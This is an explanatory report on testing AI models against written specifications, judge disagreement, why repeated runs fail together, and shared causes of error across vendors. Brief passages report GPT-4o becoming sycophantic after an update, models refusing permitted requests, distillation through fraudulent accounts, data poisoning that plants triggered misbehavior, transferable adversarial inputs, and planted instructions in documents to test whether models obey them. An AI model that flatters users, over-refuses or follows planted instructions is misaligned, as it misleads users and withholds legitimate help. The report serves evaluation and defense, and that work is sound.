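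Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested hard rules separately, presenting each to the models in four ways, from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's hard rules in 58 of 160 trials. Claude Haiku violated Anthropic's in none of 88 trials, and Claude Sonnet in three of 87. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-4o is 16 months older than the version of the Model Spec used. In a matched set of trials, the newer GPT-5.5 violated the rules 32% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The figures are also probably too high for every model, because the method tended to drop qualifications from the rules.

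#### The judge affects the score

All these scores depend on which model does the grading. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies grade the same answers, one model's compliance score moved by as much as 22 points out of 100, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. A buyer can therefore use such tests to compare models, but a claim that a model "complies 85% of the time" means little unless it names the model that did the grading.

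In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full Model Spec and 5,000 responses to judge. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and OpenAI's o3 36%. The models' overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

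In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because omitting well-established theories conflicted with the document's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible, and the researchers attribute most of the disagreements they checked to differences in interpretation rather than mistakes.

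A single judge can also contradict itself, as it did over melatonin. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 conversations with a simplified Model Spec of 57 rules. They compared each judge's verdict on a whole set of rules with its verdicts on the same rules one at a time. With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57, they conflicted in 40–80%, nearly always because the judge was more lenient when given the whole set. A longer specification covers more cases but also seems to weaken the effect of each rule.

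#### Faults in the documents

Sometimes the specification is at fault. The Model Spec tells models to try to prevent imminent physical harm, but also to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of training. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life. In the Sepolia incident, every client similarly followed a faulty rule, but the empty blocks made the fault obvious. With the Model Spec, the low scores made the models appear to be at fault.

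To search for such faults, Zhang and colleagues took 150,000 random pairs of values, such as following the task and serving a business's interests, and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 300,000 scenarios. They gave these to 12 models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever value had the larger one. The models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 scenarios.

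Some of these scenarios exposed contradictions in the Model Spec. If someone who may be a legitimate researcher asks for risky information, helping can break a safety rule, but refusing can break the rule to assume good intentions. When these rules conflict, no amount of training can make a model pass a test of both.

### What a disagreement means

A mismatch between Ethereum clients points to a bug, but two AI models may give different answers because one is wrong, the question was ambiguous, or both answers are acceptable.

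Models can legitimately differ partly because each developer writes its own document. OpenAI wants most refusals to be a single sentence with no commentary. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude models did poorly on that rule, which was never meant for them, because they often explain themselves at greater length. Rhodes and Singer found that the two Claude models broke OpenAI's hard rules in about 19% of trials, far more often than they broke Anthropic's. Part of that gap arises because OpenAI's document is harder to satisfy. Models from companies with no connection to either document also scored higher on Anthropic's.

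Models can also differ legitimately under a single document. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 scenarios in which five OpenAI models disagreed sharply, and checked every answer against the Model Spec by a majority vote of the three judges:

- In 77% of the scenarios, some models passed and others failed, as happens when one client has a bug.
- In 18%, all five passed, so the document permitted quite different answers.
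- In 5%, all five failed, which often pointed to a problem in the document.

These proportions would not hold for ordinary traffic, since the researchers chose difficult cases and the judges often disagreed. But a monitoring system that only compares answers cannot tell the three groups apart, because the disagreement looks the same in each.

Suppose a company sends the same 1,000 requests to two models. Of these, 800 have one right answer, and the models differ on 60 of them. The other 200 are open questions, and the models differ on 120. An alarm triggered by every difference will go off 180 times, but only the 60 alarms on requests with one right answer are certain to involve an error. If staff find nothing wrong when they check most alarms, they will soon stop checking.

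Agreement between models is not conclusive either. All five OpenAI models tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count these refusals as violations because the Model Spec tells models to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. Many people would say that the models were right to refuse and that the rule should be changed. Comparing the models cannot settle whether the rule or the refusals were wrong, because all of them refused.

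Disagreement between models can still show where the instructions are unclear. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), developers write detailed definitions for classifying conversations, then have models from several vendors apply them. They respond to disagreements by clarifying the definitions rather than taking a vote. An AI tool traces each disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a clarification, which a person accepts or rejects. The models have to come from different vendors because models from one family share biases and may apply an ambiguous rule the same way. A second model can thus help improve a specification even if it is a poor safeguard against errors.

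### Why models are harder to repair

Programmers can usually fix a bug in a client with a small code change that other people can inspect and retest. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer adjusts the training, which changes weights that also produce the model's other behavior. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, or prone to flattery and agreement, which went against the Model Spec. According to Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals in training. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

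A developer learns less from retesting a model than from retesting a client. OpenAI's suite has fewer than three prompts per clause. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87% on it and GPT-5 Thinking scored 89%, a difference of about 12 prompts that could easily be chance. A real decline in one kind of behavior could also go unnoticed if the model improved at something else.

When a model and the Model Spec conflict, OpenAI may change either one. That is sensible for a document about values, but it makes the document a less independent standard for testing the model. On Ethereum, no single client team can change the specification to match a bug in its own program.

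Operators can avoid retraining by changing the prompt, but they then have to test the new prompt on each model. Liao and colleagues tried to make their judges more consistent by requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one. This helped three of the six judges and made two worse.

### Tasks that do have a referee

These difficulties apply mainly to open requests, and people also use AI for many tasks with checkable answers. Code has to compile and pass its tests, a proof has to satisfy a proof checker, and a total extracted from an invoice has to match the one on the invoice. Each of these outputs can be checked without a model, even if a trained network produced it. Whether a specification exists therefore depends on the task as well as on the kind of component. A language model that adds two numbers is as easy to test as an Ethereum client, and both are easier to test than a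 hand-written program that recommends bedtimes for children.

This reply is strong, and it preserves much of the comparison with protocols. Its main limit is that a checker can only test for what somebody has written down. Suppose a programmer defines a correct sorting program as one whose output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that definition, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The definition should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

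Researchers who evaluate AI-written specifications check more than whether the text is valid. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) scores specifications written for Lean, a proof-checking language, on separate measures that include formal validity, equivalence to a trusted version and whether the specification describes the right behavior.

The table orders common tasks from the most to the least checkable.

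| Task | What decides whether the output is right | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, or a proof of a formal statement | Recalculation or a proof checker | The sum or statement may not be the one the user needed |
| Code with a reference program | Comparison with the reference on any chosen input | Inputs nobody tries, and faults in the reference |
| Code with a test suite | The tests | Any behavior the tests don't cover |
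| Extracting data from a document | A schema for the format, and the document for the values | A well-formed value from the wrong line, if nobody looks at the document |
| Answering a factual question | A reliable source, if there is one | Sources that are outdated or in dispute |
| Applying written rules to a case | A reader's judgment, guided by the text | Cases the rules leave ambiguous |
| Advice, plans and essays | Judgment alone | There may be several good answers |

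Code that can be tested against a reference program is the closest match to Ethereum, and researchers can best count how often AI-written programs fail together there.

Better instructions can make a task easier to check, up to a point. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examined 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit, a large discussion forum. A model audited the same decisions three times, each time with more of the forum's rule text. With only the rules' titles, it classed 18.2% of the decisions as ambiguous. Adding the rules' descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and adding the rest of the text cut it only to 7.4%.

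Designers can also split a request so that a program can check more of it. A program cannot verify a model's opinion that a contract is risky, but if the model must also quote the clauses it relied on, a program can confirm that they appear in the contract. In the melatonin case, a program could compare any dose in the reply with a limit set by a pharmacist, although it could not decide whether the child should take melatonin at all.

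Most products handle requests from several rows of the table, so anyone who runs two models side by side should sort the requests by row before counting disagreements. If a request for arithmetic or data extraction is clear, a disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, and a check can usually show which. For advice, a disagreement is at most a reason for a person to read both answers.

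## Random outputs and why they do not make failures independent

Repeat runs of the same AI model tend to fail on the same inputs, even though the software draws new random numbers each time. The runs are independent on any given input, but some inputs are more likely than others to cause a failure. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Repeat runs are cheaper than adding a second vendor, and they can look like second opinions because their answers often differ, unlike those from two copies of Geth.

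### Where the variation comes from

The probabilities from which the software draws each token depend on the model's scores for the possible tokens and on a setting called the temperature:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token. Each token affects the ones after it, so one different choice can change the rest of an answer.

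Even at temperature zero, which should give the same answer every time, a model's answers to the same prompt often differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

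The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, so a customer's answer depends partly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines kept the order of additions the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a separate test workload from 26 seconds to 42.

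Batching usually causes much less variation in outputs than deliberate sampling does. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), which evaluates sign language translation by having a model write and answer questions, compared repeated runs of the same process. Steps that always took the most likely token returned identical text in 98% to 99.96% of calls, compared with about 60% for the step that included random sampling.

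Variation in a model's wording is weak evidence that its failures vary. A model that gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens on one run and New York City on another is correct both times, since Queens is part of New York City. Removing the randomness wouldn't make a model right more often. The model would then fail on a given input either every time or never, which is useful for debugging but makes a second run useless as a check.

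### Why independent runs fail together

Let p(x) be the probability that a model fails on input x. An engineer can estimate p(x) by running the same input many times and counting the failures, but a few runs give a poor estimate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero in n samples, and the same is true of a failure rate. Even if a model fails 45% of the time on some input, a set of five runs will contain no failures about one time in 20.

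Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write for critical uses such as flight control. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and considered what share of those programs would fail on each input. The same mathematics applies to a language model if each run is treated as a random draw from the model's possible runs.

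For a fixed input, two runs are independent, so both fail with probability p(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of p(x)² over all the inputs that users send. By the definition of variance:

E[p(x)²] = (E[p(x)])² + Var(p(x))

The first term on the right is the multiplication rule's prediction, the square of the average failure rate. The second is the variance of p(x), which can't be negative. Two runs therefore fail together more often than the rule predicts unless p(x) is the same for every input. A low average failure rate doesn't prevent this, because a model that rarely fails may still have nearly all its failures on a few inputs.

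Suppose a model fails with probability p = 0.01 on 90% of inputs and p = 0.5 on the other 10%. On a given input, a vote of three runs fails when at least two runs fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Inputs | One run fails | Two runs both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hard (10%) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| All inputs | 5.9% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| All inputs, if failures were independent | 5.9% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

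Two runs both fail about seven times as often as independence predicts, and the vote of three is barely better than a single run. Hard inputs account for 85% of this model's failures, so a failed run is evidence that the input is hard, and the next run on it has a 43% chance of failing rather than 5.9%.

The gap grows as the reliability target gets stricter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on an average of 0.02% of inputs. If the failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty that they assumed, reaching that rate took 17 programs.

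#### How much p(x) varies in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, and an online judge tested each solution. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The correlation between two runs' pass-or-fail results ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the models. It is 0.39 in the invented example above, so these models' runs were further from independence.

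Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest scorer, failed 13.3% of its runs. If failures were independent, two runs on the same problem would both fail 1.8% of the time, but the measured variation implies about 9%. The runs used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have made them differ more. The problems also tended to be either very easy or very hard for a given model, and a set with more problems of medium difficulty would give a lower correlation.

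### Errors that a model repeats

Many systems try to reduce random errors by sampling several answers from a model and returning the most common one, a method called self-consistency. It works when the model's right answers agree and its wrong answers vary.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that can't be caught by comparing a model's samples. They asked each model trivia and science questions, took the answer it gave when always choosing the most likely next token, and drew 15 more samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Among Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector that treats disagreement among samples as a warning sign did well on inconsistent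 errors but performed at about chance, and sometimes worse, on self-consistent ones.

Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5's first answers were 97.3% correct and its majority answers 99.0%. Ku considers this gain negligible, but it cut the number of wrong answers from 28 to 10. The true gain may be smaller, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate single run. The leading models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times on the questions they still missed.

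On some tasks, voting doesn't help. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a score of 77.4 for a majority vote of three Gemini runs and 78.5 for a single call. The runs misread videos in the same ways, such as counting one thing twice because it appeared in two shots.

#### Do wrong answers scatter?

The right answer can win a vote even when a model fails on more than half its runs, provided the wrong answers differ from one another. Eckhardt and Lee's formula leaves out this possibility because they cautiously counted any majority of failures as a system failure. Whether wrong answers differ matters for language models, and reasoning seems to make their wrong answers vary less.

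Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning at length first, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

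Reasoning also made the models right more often. On average across the comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the mathematics set, a vote of eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models used reasoning. Weighting answers by how confident the model seemed didn't improve on a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

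### What resampling can and cannot remove

Resampling with a vote is good at removing occasional slips. In the example above, the vote of three cut failures on the easy inputs from 1% to 0.03%. It did not change the failure rate on the hard inputs, where p is exactly 0.5.

If p is above 0.5 for an input and the wrong answers agree, voting makes failure on that input more likely. If p is 0.6 for the hard inputs in the example, a single run fails 6.9% of the time overall. A vote of three fails 6.5% of the time, a vote of five 6.8% and a vote of seven 7.1%. The rate approaches 10% as more runs are added, because the vote becomes almost certain to pick the wrong answer for every hard input. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding programs helps at first and then hurts.

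An average score can hide this harm. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for the first model and 66% for the second. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses. Larger models get most such questions right, so voting should hurt them on fewer, but the questions where it does hurt are the ones users most need checked.

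With a reliable test of correctness, only one of the runs has to succeed. On an input with p = 0.5, all three runs fail 12.5% of the time, while the vote fails 50% of the time. In the original example, three runs with a perfect checker would fail on 1.25% of all inputs instead of 5.0%. Even a perfect checker can't help where p = 1, because every run fails.

### What a second model could add

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two models A and B, the joint failure rate is:

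E[p_A(x) p_B(x)] = E[p_A(x)] × E[p_B(x)] + Cov(p_A(x), p_B(x))

With two different models, the covariance takes the place of the variance. It is positive if the models tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one is reliable where the other is weak. A second model can therefore bring the joint failure rate down to what independence predicts, or even lower, which a second run of the same model can't do.

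To see how much the overlap matters, suppose two models each have the original failure rates of 1% on easy inputs and 50% on a hard tenth of inputs.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| A tenth (independence) | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

Both models fail on 5.9% of inputs in every row, so knowing each model's score is not enough to tell which row applies. How much the failures of real models overlap depends partly on what the models share, such as training data.

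In one comparison, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But this strict test of overlap leaves out questions that Llama3.1-70B got wrong in a different way or only some of the time, which are also joint failures.

It isn't safe to assume a negative covariance without measuring it. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that one experiment produced a negative correlation, but they call the case rather contrived and see no way to justify the assumption for a real system. They also warn against choosing a second component only because it is different. If model B fails on half of all inputs, whatever their difficulty, its failures are independent of A's, yet A and B fail together on 2.95% of inputs, which is worse than running A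 twice.

A majority vote among diverse models can fail more often than any one of them. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total, and three models each always fail on a different pair of groups. Each model fails on 2% of inputs, but each group has two models that fail on it, so the vote fails on all three groups, or 3% of inputs.

In practice, a second model often helps mainly because it is more accurate than the first. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the wrong majority answers that a method corrects and the right ones that it makes wrong. It found that answers from another model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but did not establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

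### How many runs a comparison needs

An engineer should find out how often each model's results differ between runs on the same problem before treating a disagreement between two models as a sign of diversity. The results of Zhou and colleagues imply that two runs of GPT-4.1 on the same programming problem got different verdicts about 11% of the time. A second vendor's model that differed from GPT-4.1 at that rate might add no diversity.

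It takes many runs to tell two models apart on a single input. With three runs of each, even three failures against none would happen by chance one time in ten if the models were equally reliable on that input. Four runs of each are enough if one model always fails and the other never does. An engineer needs about 60 runs of each model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

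Most buyers care about performance over many inputs, where extra runs soon stop helping. With N inputs and R runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is:

variance = (1/N) × (Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/R)

Repeating runs shrinks only the second term. For GPT-4.1, five runs on each of 99 problems give a 95% margin of error of about 8.8 percentage points. One run on each of 495 different problems would cut it to about 4.3. Even unlimited runs per problem would shrink the margin by only 14% for the median model. With five runs per problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

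Zhou and colleagues recommend running each input two or three times, which is enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the model's randomness, and spending the rest of the budget on new inputs. More repeats are worthwhile when only the tested inputs matter, as with a fixed list of requests that a product must handle. Differences in difficulty between inputs then no longer add error, and with five runs on each of the 99 problems, GPT-4.1's margin of error is only about two points.

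## What supposedly separate models have in common

Models from different companies can fail on the same inputs because much of what shapes a model comes from outside the company that sells it. Developers collect text from the same web, build on one another's published models and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to see because they show whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

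### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Two of their datasets came from public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of questions. HuggingFace's leaderboard covers open-weight models, while Stanford's Helm also covers commercial ones. For a third, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves for comparison.

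When two models on the same leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, averaged across all pairs of models.

A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong and choose among those options at random will pick the same one a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, and the chance rate there is 12.7%. When both models are wrong, every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

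Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one of the three attracts 75% of wrong answers and the others 12.5% each. Two models choosing independently would then match 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the Helm figure of 60%. That figure alone therefore doesn't show that the models have anything in common beyond being asked the same question.

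This figure is the share of joint failures that comparing the two models' answers would miss. It is not a joint failure rate, because it does not include how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to find out which pairs agreed most.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace: same wrong answer | Helm: same wrong answer | Résumés: correlation of rating errors |
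|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| Gap in size one standard deviation larger | −2.2 points | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |
| Share of variation that the regression explains | 34% | 61% | 42% |

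On Helm, how often two models make the same errors depends much more on their accuracy than on their vendors. Two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy share about 74% of their wrong answers even if they come from different vendors. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get a pair whose errors match unusually often.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

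They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but using many models clearly didn't give them 20 independent chances.

### An audit of shared causes

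A regression can test only the features that developers disclose. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) sorts what models can share into several categories and notes that changing vendors addresses only some of them, because vendors' training data still overlaps. The table adapts that approach to a buyer's choice of a second model.

| Shared cause | How it makes models fail alike | What an outsider can find out |
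|---|---|---|
| Web text and code | Models learn the same false claims and bad habits, and have the same gaps | Little, because most developers don't publish their training data |
| Base model | Models that start from the same weights keep many of the same faults | Often the name of the base for open-weight models, but rarely for closed ones |
| Another model's outputs | The new model picks up the old one's errors along with its skills | Little beyond accusations and suspiciously similar answers |
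| Human raters and preference data | Models learn the same people's tastes | Little, unless the developer used a public dataset |
| Benchmarks | Developers fix the weaknesses that popular tests reveal and overlook others | Which scores a developer reports, but seldom how it trained for them |
| Inference software | One bug affects every model that runs on the program | Everything if the buyer runs the models, otherwise whatever the host discloses |
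| The buyer's own prompts and documents | Both models receive the same bad instruction or false document | Everything |

#### Web text and code

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs that nine models wrote. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Ghanem attributes this to the public code the models learned from. That is plausible, though such mistakes are also easy to make in C.

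Models may also share gaps in their knowledge of subjects that the web barely covers. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the questions.

The effect of shared data is hard to test directly. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that, among models that forecast numerical series, one whose training data included Wikipedia traffic had a modest advantage in forecasting such traffic. Settling the question would require a benchmark sorted by whether each item was in each model's training data, and most developers don't disclose enough to build one.

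#### Base models and distillation

Many open-weight models are made by fine-tuning another developer's model, which means training its existing weights further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's style and specialty more than its general knowledge, so two fine-tuned versions of the same base model are a poor choice for a diverse pair.

Distillation passes on a model's behavior without its weights. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, according to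 Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If so, a buyer who paired DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi would have two models trained on output from the same model.

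Most of these claims come from competitors, but a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also found evidence of the general practice. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). None of this evidence shows how many of a teacher model's errors its student models repeat.

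Even the vendor of a teacher model may not know who has copied it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but purchases of other people's conversations with a model are much harder to prevent. Developers can also collect another model's outputs by accident, because people post them on the web.

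#### Human ratings

Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. If two developers use the same labeling supplier or dataset, their models can learn the same raters' tastes, including any preference for confident-sounding answers.

The evidence for this cause is thin. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. It suggested similar training on human feedback as one explanation, along with shared web text and similar architectures. But those correlations would be high even without a shared cause, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to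 every question have perfectly correlated errors.

#### Benchmarks

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives an example of how a test can shape training data. The public tuning set SmolTalk includes instructions modeled on those in IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether models follow exact instructions. SmolTalk's makers removed IFEval's own prompts but kept the reusable templates. Every model tuned on SmolTalk is therefore trained for the same test. Such models may do well on instructions of that form and still share weaknesses that the test doesn't cover.

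#### Inference software

Bugs in serving software can affect otherwise unrelated models. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied failures reported by users of open models. Problems with infrastructure or user configuration caused 74% of the failures for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 58% for DeepSeek. This suggests that adding a second model on the same server software wouldn't protect against many faults, though similar categories of failure don't prove that the models failed together. A buyer who runs open models can fix this by using different server software for each.

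### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for overlap between models' answers to requests that have no right answer. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a slogan. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the maximum.

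Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began descriptions of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. The researchers suggested shared data or contamination with AI-written text as possible causes, but did not test either.

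Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and these typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs of answers from the same model in one of the original tests, so some excess similarity remains.

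When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected most of the answers were AI-generated.

Jiang and colleagues also found a way that training on preferences could narrow models' answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared them with scores from language models and reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model that arbitrarily scored one good answer above the others would push a language model toward that answer, and developers whose reward models favored the same answer would get similar language models.

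Because a river metaphor isn't a failure, these results provide little evidence about whether models fail together. They matter more to someone who uses several models to get a range of ideas. Changing the prompt may help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unusual imagery made the wording and structure of answers more varied, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

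### Attacks that affect several models

Multiplying two models' failure rates assumes that nobody chooses inputs to exploit their weaknesses. Even if both models fail together on only 100 ordinary inputs in a million, an attacker who finds one can send it as often as they like. A low joint failure rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence of security.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material on public sites where developers gather text and code for training, so that a model trained on it learns to misbehave in certain situations. Ghanem cites experiments in which a handful of crafted files made a code-writing model suggest insecure code, and others showing that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost. If several developers collect the same poisoned page, their models may acquire the same fault. The experiments on code-writing models don't show how often this would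 happen across vendors, which filter and weight their data differently.

Another kind of attack uses an adversarial input, designed to make a model fail. Inputs that work on one model sometimes work on another, and Ghanem, relying on older research, associates this especially with models that share a base, a teacher or an architecture. Attackers can develop an input privately on an open-weight model, then try it on a commercial one. Adding a second model makes the attack harder if the input has to work on both, but how much harder depends on how closely the models are related.

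Outsiders can test for some of this exposure. Ghanem suggests planting canaries (harmless, distinctive pieces of text) in public sources. If two models later reproduce the same canary, both probably trained on that source. Buyers can also place harmless test instructions in the documents their models read, to see whether both models wrongly follow them.

### Hard questions or shared ancestry

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard or misleading for anyone. As Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs, variation in difficulty is enough to produce joint failures. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reexamined the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, with a formula from educational testing:

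probability of a correct response = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ sets how easy item i is, and aᵢ sets how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones. Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as an item so that the formula could also account for tempting wrong answers. They checked whether models still erred together more often than the formula predicted. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

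This result doesn't rule out shared ancestry, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same gap in its training data, the formula treats the questions in that gap as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 programs of one type, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The programs seemed unrelated until the researchers added programs of other types to the analysis.

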